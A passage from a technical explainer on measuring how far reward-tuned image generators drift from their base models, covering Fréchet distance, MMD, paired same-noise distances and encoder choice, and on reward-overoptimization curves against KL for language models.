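where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and ½ marks a matrix square root. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the base model's feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the tuned model's has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The same formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances. Computed on 2,048 features from Inception, it is known as the Fréchet Inception Distance,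 or FID.

Two clouds with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero, whatever their shapes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two images are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent images from the tuned model, and y and y′ are independent images from the base model. The formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Passaro and colleagues use a version written in terms of distances:

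MMD² = E‖x − y‖ᵇ − ½·E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − ½·E‖y − y′‖ᵇ

with b = 1.75. They apply it directly to the generator's latents, without an encoder.

Suppose each image has a single feature, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability for the base model, and 0 with probability 3/4 or ±2 with probability 1/8 each for the tuned model. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. With b = 1, the average distance between the two collections is 1.25, and the average distance within each is 0.875 for the tuned model and 1 for the base model. Subtracting half of each within-collection average gives MMD² = 1.25 − 0.4375 − 0.5 = 0.3125.

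### The base model's images, real photographs and diversity

In most papers on image generation, FID means the distance between a model's images and a collection of real photographs, and a lower value is better. Papers on reward tuning often use FID for the distance to the base model's images, where a lower value only means less drift. Diversity is measured without a second collection, often as the average DreamSim distance between pairs of images that a model makes for the same prompt.

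The three can change independently. In the table below, a single feature has a mean of 0 for the base model's images and 3 for real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The base model is therefore at a distance of 9 from the photographs and has a variance of 4.

| Tuned model's mean and standard deviation | Fréchet distance to base | Fréchet distance to photographs | Variance (diversity) |
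|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| −3 and 2 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The first two models are equally far from the base model, but one has moved onto the photographs in feature space and the other has moved away from them. The last two are also equally far from it, although one has lost most of its diversity and the other has more than doubled it.

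The Fréchet distance also responds weakly to lost diversity. If tuning halves the variance in every direction and leaves the mean unchanged, the distance is about 9% of the base model's total feature variance (a fraction of (1 − √½)²). If all the images collapse onto the mean, it is 100%. Researchers therefore report diversity separately.

Rewards that score one image at a time do not measure diversity. Passaro and colleagues tracked a model during training on GenEval. Within 30 steps, its held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while its DreamSim diversity, which measures how much the images for a prompt differ, fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

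### One prompt at a time

A developer can pool the images from all prompts into one collection per model, or compute a distance for each prompt and average the results. Pooling can hide large changes because images differ much more between prompts than within a prompt.

Suppose the base model's feature has mean −10 for the prompt "a wolf" and +10 for the prompt "a bus", with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The pooled collection has mean 0 and variance 101. If the tuned model makes the same average wolf and the same average bus every time, its pooled variance is 100, and the pooled Fréchet distance is only 0.0025. The per-prompt distance is 1, equal to the base model's entire variance for that prompt. A model that swapped the base model's wolf and bus images would have a pooled distance of 0 and a per-prompt distance of 400.

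Several papers on reward tuning use the per-prompt version. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) computed it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 from batches of 64 images to measure how well tuning preserves the original model. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) did the same for Stable Diffusion 3 and also plotted the distance against the reward during training, because values at the last step do not fully capture how methods differ.

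### What 64 images can and can't establish

The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but a batch of 64 images can vary in at most 63 directions. Two such batches from the same model will vary in partly different directions by chance, so the Fréchet distance between them will be well above zero.

The error can be very large. If the features were independent with variance 1, two batches of 64 images from the same model would have a Fréchet distance of roughly 3,500, though the true distance is zero. A collapsed model that produced only one image, with features exactly at the base model's mean, would get about 2,080 and so appear closer to the base model than the base model's own second batch. Inception features are strongly correlated, so the error is smaller in practice, but it still tends to be larger for more diverse models. Using the same number of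 images for every model makes the comparison fairer but does not entirely remove this problem.

Passaro and colleagues also compute their per-prompt values from 64 images. They warn that these values are far larger than standard ones and meaningful only relative to one another. A per-prompt FID of 111 can't be compared with an ordinary FID computed from tens of thousands of images, or with a per-prompt FID computed from a different number of images.

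A distance from the base model can be compared with a noise floor, which is the distance between two separate batches of base-model images. Passaro and colleagues measure this floor by splitting 28,800 base-model images into halves, and use it to calibrate one of their training penalties. In their evaluation, however, every model starts from the same 64 noise arrays per prompt, so an unchanged copy of the base model would reproduce its images and its distance would be zero. MMD has an estimator that is correct on average for any number of images, but individual estimates are noisy with small batches.

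### Drift at the same reward

Passaro and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of set distances. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, one with GenEval as the reward and the other with text-reading accuracy. Drift usually grows during training, so a model that has trained less would look better for that reason alone. They therefore compared each model at the first saved version to reach a chosen reward, such as 0.95 on GenEval.

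They ran their own method, DFR, and its baseline, RAM, with three random seeds each, and counted a setting as reaching a threshold only if all three runs did so. They had one saved model for each of the other methods. They computed drift and diversity on 256 prompts with 64 images per prompt, or 16,384 images for each model and prompt set. The table gives the results at a GenEval score of 0.95, with the base model's diversity for comparison. RAM penalises the velocity gap with strength β, which the paper calls the KL coefficient.

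| Method | FID to base | DINOv2 Fréchet distance to base | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.302 |
| AWM | 159 | 1,412 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards (GenEval 0.94) | 145 | 1,468 | 0.102 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 | 1,352 | 0.109 |
| RSM (GenEval 0.94) | 133 | 1,271 | 0.142 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 133 | 1,211 | 0.163 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117 | 1,078 | 0.170 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 1,019 | 0.155 |
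| RAM, β = 3 | 113 | 1,030 | 0.184 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 115 | 1,034 | 0.218 |
| DFR with MMD | 111 | 990 | 0.200 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 111 | 980 | 0.199 |

Models with almost the same proxy reward thus differ in drift by more than 40%. On DrawBench, a set of prompts from outside the training task, the range is even wider, from 117 to 184. A model's reward is therefore a poor indicator of how far it moved to reach that reward. Diversity also varies among models at about the same distance. Flow-GRPO and the DreamSim version of DFR have FIDs of 114 and 115, but diversities of 0.155 and 0.218.

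The DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards, including PickScore, had a larger DINOv2 distance from the base model than the one trained on GenEval alone, and its images were no more diverse.

Raising the KL coefficient from 1 to 3 reduced RAM's FID from 133 to 113 and its standard deviation across seeds from 16 to 3. But at β = 4, the reward in every run peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, and the setting missed the 0.95 threshold.

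On text rendering, raising β from 2 to 5 reduced FID from 219 to 137 and increased diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, but training took about twice as long to reach a score of 0.96. At β = 4, FID was already down to 138. The reward levelled off at 0.95 with β = 8 and at 0.92 with β = 12.

### Penalising the set distance during training

Passaro and colleagues wanted to do better than any setting of β by also penalising changes in the finished images. A set distance belongs to a whole collection, while policy-gradient methods need a score for each image. Their method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), works out how the distance would change if the model made a given image slightly more often, and gives the image a bonus if the distance would fall. For MMD the bonus is

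bonus(x) = (average distance from x to the tuned model's other images) − (average distance from x to the base model's images)

The first part favours images that differ from the rest of the tuned model's output, which counteracts collapse. The second part penalises images that the base model is unlikely to produce.

During training, the tuned model makes 24 images per prompt, and the method compares each one with the other 23 and with eight stored images from the base model. It centres the resulting bonuses within the group, multiplies them by a chosen weight and adds them to the images' relative scores. No gradients pass through the distance, so the method also works with rewards that are not differentiable. The method keeps the velocity penalty.

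The Fréchet version penalises shifts in the mean and covariance of the features. It pools the mean over all prompts and averages the covariance within prompts, because 24 images are too few to estimate a separate covariance for each prompt. The DreamSim version rewards only distance from the model's other images and does not use the base model.

At a GenEval score of 0.95, the reduction in drift was modest. FID was 111, compared with 113 for the best RAM setting, a difference within the variation between seeds, though the DINOv2 distance fell by 4% to 5%. At 0.96, which RAM reached only with β = 2, the MMD version reduced FID from 120 to 111, and the DreamSim version raised diversity by 29%, from 0.174 to 0.225. On text rendering, the Fréchet version had an FID of 121, compared with 137 for RAM at β = 5.

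The penalty made each training step at most 9% longer. The most diverse GenEval model still lost about a quarter of the base model's diversity. Passaro and colleagues also point out that such a penalty preserves the base model's biases along with its diversity.

### When an encoder has been used in training

A set distance can have the same problem as a reward. A model trained to minimise a distance in one encoder's features may learn changes that affect that encoder in particular. Passaro and colleagues therefore do not count a measure as a test of a model if the measure's encoder, or a closely related one, was used to train that model. The DreamSim version of DFR uses the part of DreamSim built on DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, so for that version they exclude the DINOv2 distance and the diversity computed with the DINO part. They instead judge its diversity with the part of DreamSim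 built on OpenCLIP, a CLIP-like network. The MMD version uses no encoder, so all the measures count for it.

Their text-rendering results show why the rule matters. On that task's prompts, the DreamSim version had a diversity of 0.355 when measured with the DINO part it trained on, above the base model's 0.307. Measured with the OpenCLIP part, its diversity was 0.224, below the base model's 0.258. Someone who had only the first measure would conclude that tuning had increased diversity.

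Whether an encoder is too closely related to the training encoders to serve as a test is a matter of judgement. The Fréchet version trains on features from CLIP, among others, but Passaro and colleagues count the OpenCLIP part of DreamSim as a test of it because that network was trained on different data and then adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. On text rendering at β = 5, the gain in diversity over RAM was 11% when measured with the OpenCLIP part but only 1% with the DINO part. The larger gain may be partly due to OpenCLIP's similarity to CLIP. On GenEval, diversity improved on both measures.

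### Distance and diversity in VARD and DRIFT

*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses per-prompt FID to check whether a penalty on the denoising steps also keeps the finished images close to the base model's. The method trains a second network to predict the finished image's reward from a partly denoised array. The generator learns from this prediction at every step, with a penalty on the squared difference between its output and the base model's.

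Dai and colleagues averaged the per-prompt FID over prompts and plotted it against the reward. VARD stayed closest to the base model as the reward rose, while models trained without the penalty moved further away and tended to produce low-fidelity images. VARD also scored highest on HPS version 2 when they trained on other rewards and held that one out. In this case, less drift went with better held-out scores, and a penalty on the steps limited the change in the output.

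Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, found that a model can preserve diversity without staying close to its base. Their method, DRIFT (an acronym unrelated to drift as used here), extends GRPO, the group-based training that Flow-GRPO uses, in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group that resemble one another, adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, and rewards each image for its DreamSim distance from the others in its group. Passaro and colleagues show that this reward is the same as their DreamSim bonus, up to a constant factor.

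The next table shows results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the base model's images that lie close to the tuned model's images in a feature space, so the base model scores 1. CADS adds noise to the prompt's representation when generating images and involves no reward tuning.

| Generator and method | Reward | FID to base | DreamSim diversity | Recall |
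|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion v1.5** | | | | |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0 | 0.751 | 1 |
| CADS | 0.28 | 8.3 | 0.777 | 0.653 |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 23.7 | 0.414 | 0.220 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.67 | 18.1 | 0.472 | 0.336 |
| DRIFT | 0.94 | 22.1 | 0.627 | 0.339 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | | | | |
| Base model | 0.29 | 0 | 0.649 | 1 |
| CADS | 0.27 | 5.8 | 0.691 | 0.598 |
| GRPO | 0.80 | 47.3 | 0.361 | 0.081 |
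| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 42.4 | 0.394 | 0.117 |
| DRIFT | 0.94 | 36.3 | 0.459 | 0.181 |

On both generators, DRIFT had higher reward and diversity than the average of the other tuned models (six on v1.5 and five on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium). Its FID to the base model was 5% lower than their average on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but 4% higher on v1.5. With HPS version 2 as the reward, it was 9% lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2% higher on v1.5. These differences depend on the choice of baselines. DRIFT had a lower FID than plain GRPO in all four settings, but compared with GRPO with a KL penalty, its FID was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and higher on v1.5.

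On v1.5, DRIFT's DreamSim diversity was a third higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, but recall was almost the same. This suggests that the DRIFT-tuned model's images differed more from each other without covering much more of what the base model produced. DRIFT also trains on DreamSim, so the gain in DreamSim diversity would not count as a test under Passaro and colleagues' rule.

These FIDs are not comparable with those in the GenEval table. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a single mean and covariance for each model's images, apparently pooled over prompts, and they did not match the models on reward for this comparison. On v1.5, DRIFT reached a reward of 0.94 and GRPO with a KL penalty reached 0.67, so DRIFT's greater distance may partly reflect its higher reward. The base model's FID is zero because its images are compared with themselves, and a fresh batch would score above zero.

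### What each encoder leaves out

Inception learned only object categories, so its features need not reflect differences within a category. Passaro and colleagues cite Stein and colleagues (2023), who found that Inception features agree poorly with people's judgements of modern generators and recommended DINOv2. The two sets of features can also give different measurements of drift. In the GenEval comparison, the two DiffusionNFT models had nearly identical FIDs from the base model, 144 and 145, but the one trained on several rewards was 9% further away in DINOv2 features.

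CLIP was trained to match images to captions, so its features probably give little weight to details that captions seldom mention, such as whether a hand is well formed. LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture. DreamSim also responds to layout, pose and content, but it combines CLIP-like and DINO networks and may miss the same details as they do. A sixth finger or a bent racket takes up a small part of the picture and might barely change any of these features, even if it appeared in every image.

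Latents retain much of an image's fine detail, but distances between them are as oversensitive to small shifts as pixel comparisons. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore expected latents to miss meaningful differences and chose DreamSim instead. As a training penalty, however, latents worked about as well as encoders. Passaro and colleagues' MMD penalty, which uses latents, tied with their Fréchet penalty, which uses three encoders, on every measure of drift.

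Two encoders from different families give a better check than one, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look at the images. Even with a perfect encoder, a set distance does not account for which images came from the same starting noise. If tuning changed the image that each starting noise produces but left the overall collection the same, the set distance would be zero, and only comparing images made from the same noise would reveal the change.

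## Distances between images made from the same prompt and noise

The paired distance compares individual images instead of whole sets. Both models receive the same prompt and the same starting noise, and the developer measures how far apart the two resulting images are. If G_P(c, z) is the tuned model's image for prompt c and noise z, and G_Q(c, z) is the base model's, then

paired distance = E[ d( G_P(c, z), G_Q(c, z) ) ]

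where the average runs over prompts and noise arrays. The distance d can be LPIPS, DreamSim or the distance between two DINOv2 vectors. An unchanged copy of the base model scores zero, and the estimate is correct on average for any number of pairs, which is not true of the Fréchet distance.

### Making the pairs

The developer picks a list of prompts and draws a few noise arrays for each. Both models then generate images from these with the same sampler, number of steps, guidance weight and image size. If the sampler also adds noise at every step, that noise must be the same for both models. Resetting the random number generator to the same seed before each image usually ensures this.

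Pairs that don't share their noise give a misleading result. For unrelated images, the average squared distance between features is

E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q

so an unchanged copy of a base model with total feature variance V would score 2V instead of zero. A tuned model that had collapsed to one image at the base model's mean would score only V. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, point out the same bias in the average cosine similarity between two sets of images, which favours less diverse sets.

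The same seed does not guarantee the same image. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated images alone and in batches with six models. Exact repeats of a run were identical to the last bit. For most models, though, the other images in the batch affected the result, probably because a GPU adds numbers in a different order when the batch has a different shape, which changes the rounding. For the diffusion model SDXL, the average LPIPS between images generated alone and in a batch was only 0.013. For Janus-Pro-7B, from the autoregressive family that Hong and colleagues tuned, it was 0.35 to 0.38, and switching to another type of GPU had about as large an effect.

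Both models should therefore run on the same type of GPU, with the same numerical precision and the same batches. This may not be enough for autoregressive models. If rounding errors can change the picture that much, almost any change to the network might too, even a harmless one.

### Two seeds as a yardstick

An LPIPS of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself. A useful reference is the base model's diversity, measured as the distance d between two images it makes from the same prompt but different noise. If the paired distance is close to this value, the tuned model's image is about as different from its base-model partner as another base-model image would be.

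In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured these distances on FLUX.1-dev, a large flow model. They were studying faster samplers, so every image came from the same network. They compared each image with the model's 50-step image and averaged the distances over 200 prompts.

| Change from the reference | Average LPIPS | Share of the two-seed distance |
|---|---|---|
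| 100 steps, same noise | 0.20 | 34% |
| 50 steps, different noise | 0.58 | 100% |
| 4 steps, same noise | 0.62 | 107% |

A tuned model with a paired LPIPS of 0.20 would have changed its images no more than doubling the number of steps does. The last row shows that LPIPS can exceed the two-seed distance. Images made in very few steps tend to be blurred, and LPIPS measures the blur as well as the change in content.

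*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compared the effect of changing the seed with that of changing a style word in the prompt. The median squared difference between latents was about 1 for a new seed and about 0.25 for a new style word.

For each prompt, the distance between the base and tuned models' images made from the same noise can be divided by the typical distance between base-model images made from different noise. This makes prompts easier to compare, because the typical distance varies between them. The typical distance should be measured on the base model, because a tuned model that has lost diversity would give a smaller value. A ratio near 1 could mean that the tuned model makes the same range of images but assigns them to different noise arrays, or that it makes one typical image every time. Measuring the tuned model's diversity separates the two cases.

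### Why a set distance cannot exceed the paired distance

For squared distances in any one feature space,

Fréchet distance ≤ W₂² ≤ mean squared paired distance

where W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two models' features.

The inequality on the right follows from the definition of W₂², which is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of pairing tuned-model images with base-model images. Sharing the noise is one way to pair them, so the average squared distance it gives can't be smaller than W₂².

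To prove the left inequality, take the best pairing. Its average squared distance depends only on the means and covariances of the paired features, so we can replace the features with jointly Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances without changing the average. This gives a pairing of two Gaussians, whose average squared distance is at least the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them, which is what the Fréchet formula computes.

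The Fréchet distance, W₂² and the mean squared paired distance can all differ, as in the earlier example where the Fréchet distance did not detect a change of shape. The base model's feature was −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the tuned model's was 0 with probability 3/4 or ±2 with probability 1/8 each. The Fréchet distance is 0. In the best pairing, each tuned value differs from its base value by 1, so W₂² is 1. The mean squared paired distance can be anything from 1, if the same noise gives low values in both models, to 3, if the order is reversed.

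The ordering holds for each prompt and for pooled images, since both images in a pair share a prompt. It also holds for DreamSim, because the cosine distance between two vectors of length 1 is half their squared Euclidean distance.

When both are measured in the same features, the set distance is a lower bound on the paired distance, so a small paired distance guarantees a small set distance, but not the reverse.

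### A model that reverses its noise

Suppose tuning produced a model that treats each noise array z as the base model treats −z:

G_P(c, z) = G_Q(c, −z)

Suppose a tuned model flips the sign of the starting noise z and then runs the base model. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so −z is exactly as likely as z, and the tuned model makes the same images as the base model with the same probabilities. The output KL and every exact set distance are zero, and diversity is unchanged. Nobody using random seeds could tell the two models apart, yet nearly every pair of images made from the same prompt and noise would show two different pictures.

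Images made from the same noise by the base and tuned models can be further apart than two base-model images made from independent seeds. Suppose the base model outputs the single number 3z and the tuned model outputs −3z. Their mean squared difference is E[(6z)²] = 36, while for two base-model outputs from independent seeds it is 18. Real generators behave somewhat like this. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that images made from z and −z are negatively correlated, pixel by pixel, across many diffusion models.

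Reward tuning is unlikely to reverse the noise, because it starts from the base model's weights and changes them gradually. But it need not preserve which noise gives which image. *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the starting noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt, and a slight change in the network's first few predictions could have a similar effect.

### Locating the change

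A developer can look at each pair of images directly. Sorting prompts by their paired distance shows where the model changed, for example only on prompts that ask for lettering. A set distance computed for each prompt can also show this, but it needs dozens of images per prompt and does not indicate which images to compare.

Measuring the same pairs with several distances helps identify what changed. If LPIPS is high and DreamSim low, colour or texture has probably changed while the layout and subject have stayed the same, though DreamSim can also detect some differences in texture. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026), DreamSim was more consistent than LPIPS or a third metric, DISTS, at rating two crops of an original texture as closer than a crop and a generated imitation. Shrinking both images before comparing them removes fine detail, so a distance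 that remains large suggests a change in composition or broad colour. Duan and colleagues made this check at 128 × 128 pixels and also compared where an object detector found the objects.

The starting noise fixes the composition very early. Duan and colleagues compared the model's early predictions of the finished image after subtracting what all seeds for the prompt had in common. When they redrew only the fine detail of the noise, the new predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with the original ones. Redrawing only the coarse part brought the similarity to within 0.04 of zero. Coarse structure was settled while t was still above 0.9.

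The paired distance is likely to be very sensitive to changes in the first steps, which have the least weight in the trajectory KL for flow models, with (1 − t)/t below 0.11. A small change in those steps could produce a different picture from the same noise while the trajectory KL stays low.

Duan and colleagues also tested how much of a fast sampler's error arose early. They replaced its unfinished array near t = 0.9 with the one from the 50-step sampler and let the fast sampler finish. The distance to the reference image fell by 25% to 52%. The same test would work on a tuned model. The base model would generate down to t = 0.9, and the tuned model would complete the image. Any drop in the paired distance would be due to the early steps.

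Those early steps also affect the reward. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and added fixed vectors, fitted to imitate a reward-tuned version, to its activations. Vectors applied only in the first half of the steps, and only to the processing of the prompt, recovered 89.5% of the gain in text-reading accuracy and 73.7% of the gain in PickScore. Much of the intended improvement can therefore come from the steps that set the layout, so a successful model may well have a large paired distance.

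### An early use in LyCORIS

In 2023, Yeh and colleagues used paired images to evaluate LyCORIS, their library of methods for teaching Stable Diffusion 1.5 new characters, objects and styles from example images, without a reward. They tested whether a model that had learned a new subject, such as a stuffed toy, could still draw in other styles as the base model did. Their prompts asked for the subject as a pencil drawing, a watercolour, pixel art, or a painting in the manner of Van Gogh or Monet.

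For each prompt and seed, they generated one image with the base model and one with the tuned model, and computed a style loss between them. This uses VGG-19, an older image-recognition network, at five of its layers. For layer i, let ψᵢ(x) be a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each position in the image x. The Gram matrix

Gᵢ(x) = ψᵢ(x)·ψᵢ(x)ᵀ / (number of entries in ψᵢ(x))

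records which features occur together, summed over all positions. The style loss is

L(x, x′) = Σᵢ ‖Gᵢ(x) − Gᵢ(x′)‖²

The Gram matrices do not record where things are in the image, so moving an object changes the loss very little, while replacing brushstrokes with smooth shading can change it a lot. This suited the purpose because the new subject was supposed to change the content.

The study also used three other encoders: DINOv2 to measure the output's diversity and its similarity to the training images, CLIP to measure how well the output matched the prompt, and ConvNeXt V2 to check whether the choice of encoder affected the results.

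The evaluation covered 234 saved models, with 14,900 images from each. Longer training, or a higher learning rate within a reasonable range, generally made the new subject more accurate but moved the style further from the base model's. Style preservation was only weakly correlated with diversity, so comparing the pairs added information that a diversity score would not have provided.

Yeh and colleagues converted the losses to ranks among their own models, so the results do not give a scale for other studies. The measure was also not fully reliable. For stuffed toys, it indicated that one method preserved style less well than the others, but the researchers could not see this in the images.

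### Comparing reward-tuning methods from the same noise

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, applied the same idea to reward tuning. Their method, RMMD, first trains a diffusion model to generate in fewer steps, then tunes it on a reward with penalties for departing from the untuned fast model. To compare RMMD with other methods, they tuned a two-step generator to make images that CLIP would match with the word "red", "Picasso" or "watercolor". Every version then generated a bullfinch from the same starting noise, with the same random seed for the noise added later.

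| Method | How it uses the reward | Change in the images |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | Passes gradients through the last step only | Same content, with red shadows, cubic shapes or patchy textures, and less sharpness |
| DRaFT-2 | Passes gradients through both steps | Drastic changes, such as colouring everything red |
| HyperNoise | Trains a small network to alter the starting noise | Broad colour shifts, towards blue for "Picasso" and white for "watercolor" |
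| RMMD | Passes gradients through one step, with penalties | Subtle changes that fit the requested word |

Jacq and colleagues describe the DRaFT-1 textures as artifacts that exploit CLIP's features. The bird and its surroundings did not change, so a distance that responds mainly to layout and subject might have been small even though the model was exploiting the reward. LPIPS or a style loss would have been more likely to register the change. One would expect DRaFT-1's changes to be limited to fine detail, because it learns only from the last step, after the composition has largely been settled.

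They judged these images by eye and did not report a paired distance. The examples come from one class of bird and three simple rewards. The comparison shows that reward exploitation can leave an image's content intact, but not how often this happens.

Published paired distances for reward-tuned generators are rare. Authors often show a few pairs side by side, but the number they report is a distance between sets of images or a reward. Meral and colleagues paired images by prompt and noise, but used the pairs to measure gains in reward. On GenEval, their fixed vectors solved 91.4% of the cases that the base model had failed and the tuned model had solved. For comparison, the tuned model solved 93.3% of the same cases when given a new seed.

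LPIPS between matched images is more common in neighbouring fields than in reward tuning. *FreeSliders* (2025), for instance, uses it to compare an image with versions edited to strengthen or weaken a concept. Reward tuning has no usual range of values yet, so a developer who measures a paired distance has to judge it against the distance between images the base model makes from the same prompt with two different seeds.

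## Curves of reward against distance from the base model

A divergence curve plots a model's scores against its distance from the base model at many points in training, so a developer can see where moving further away raised or lowered the scores. A single distance isn't enough to tell whether tuning has gone too far.

### Building and reading a curve

During training, the developer saves a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The developer then generates images from each checkpoint using the same prompts, ideally ones not used in training, and computes the checkpoint's distance from the base model, its proxy reward and at least one held-out score. The developer plots distance on the horizontal axis and the scores on the vertical axis. Because the scores come in different units, it helps to subtract the base model's average from each one, so that every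 line starts at zero, and then divide by the base model's standard deviation for that score.

Another approach is to train several models with different penalty strengths and plot only the final version of each. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) compares methods this way. The two approaches produce the same curve only if a penalty has the same effect as stopping early.

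Early in training, the proxy reward and the held-out score usually rise together. Overoptimization starts where the held-out score begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. If the held-out score is only rising more slowly, the images are still improving.

A slower rise can come from random error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is an image's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Images that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then be only 1 point above average in quality, because noise accounts for half of the excess. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that quality never falls in this case. A held-out score that starts to fall therefore suggests a more serious flaw in the proxy than independent, normally distributed noise.

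### The original curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked with language models. Their experiments required far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxy rewards. The gold score was therefore both a held-out score and, by design, the true target.

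They optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. For best-of-n sampling, the KL from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of only about 5.9 nats.

With d as the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score closely followed

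R = d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling

where α and β are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various shapes. They tested the best-of-n formula by settling on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then extending the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

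Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 under reinforcement learning. The slope of the curve is α − β − β·ln d, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1 = 1. The peak is therefore at d of about 2.72, or a KL of about 7.4. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = α/β = 2, at a KL of about 54.6.

| KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
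| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The top of the curve is flat. The gain is within 10% of its maximum anywhere between a KL of 4 and 16, so stopping at half or twice the best KL loses little of the gain. The flatness also makes the peak hard to locate when scores are noisy. The peak's position depends strongly on the constants. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from a KL of 7.4 to 20.1.

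With the same constants, the best-of-n formula peaks at a KL of 1 and returns to zero at 4. Real constants differ between the two methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Changes unrelated to the reward can add KL without affecting either score, and a targeted change that adds little KL can alter behaviour a great deal.

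### Direct alignment and the size of the KL budget

Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summarising Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The held-out score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to ones in the dataset.

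This share generally rose and then fell as the KL increased. With weak penalties, models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with a method called IPO was an exception, showing little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but do not favour either formula.

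Locating the peak in this way requires a trusted held-out score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, instead derive a KL budget from the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. In their model there are many possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. If the tuned model stays within a KL of K from the base model, its average gain in true reward satisfies

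gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit involving K arises because the base model samples responses independently of their rewards, and a model close to it cannot favour good responses very strongly. The other limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of Gaussian draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

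For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, about 600 of the compared responses are relevant to each prompt. The data limit is then ln 601, or 6.4 nats, so the gain cannot exceed 3.6σ even with a larger KL budget. Doubling the data raises the data limit by only about 0.7 nats.

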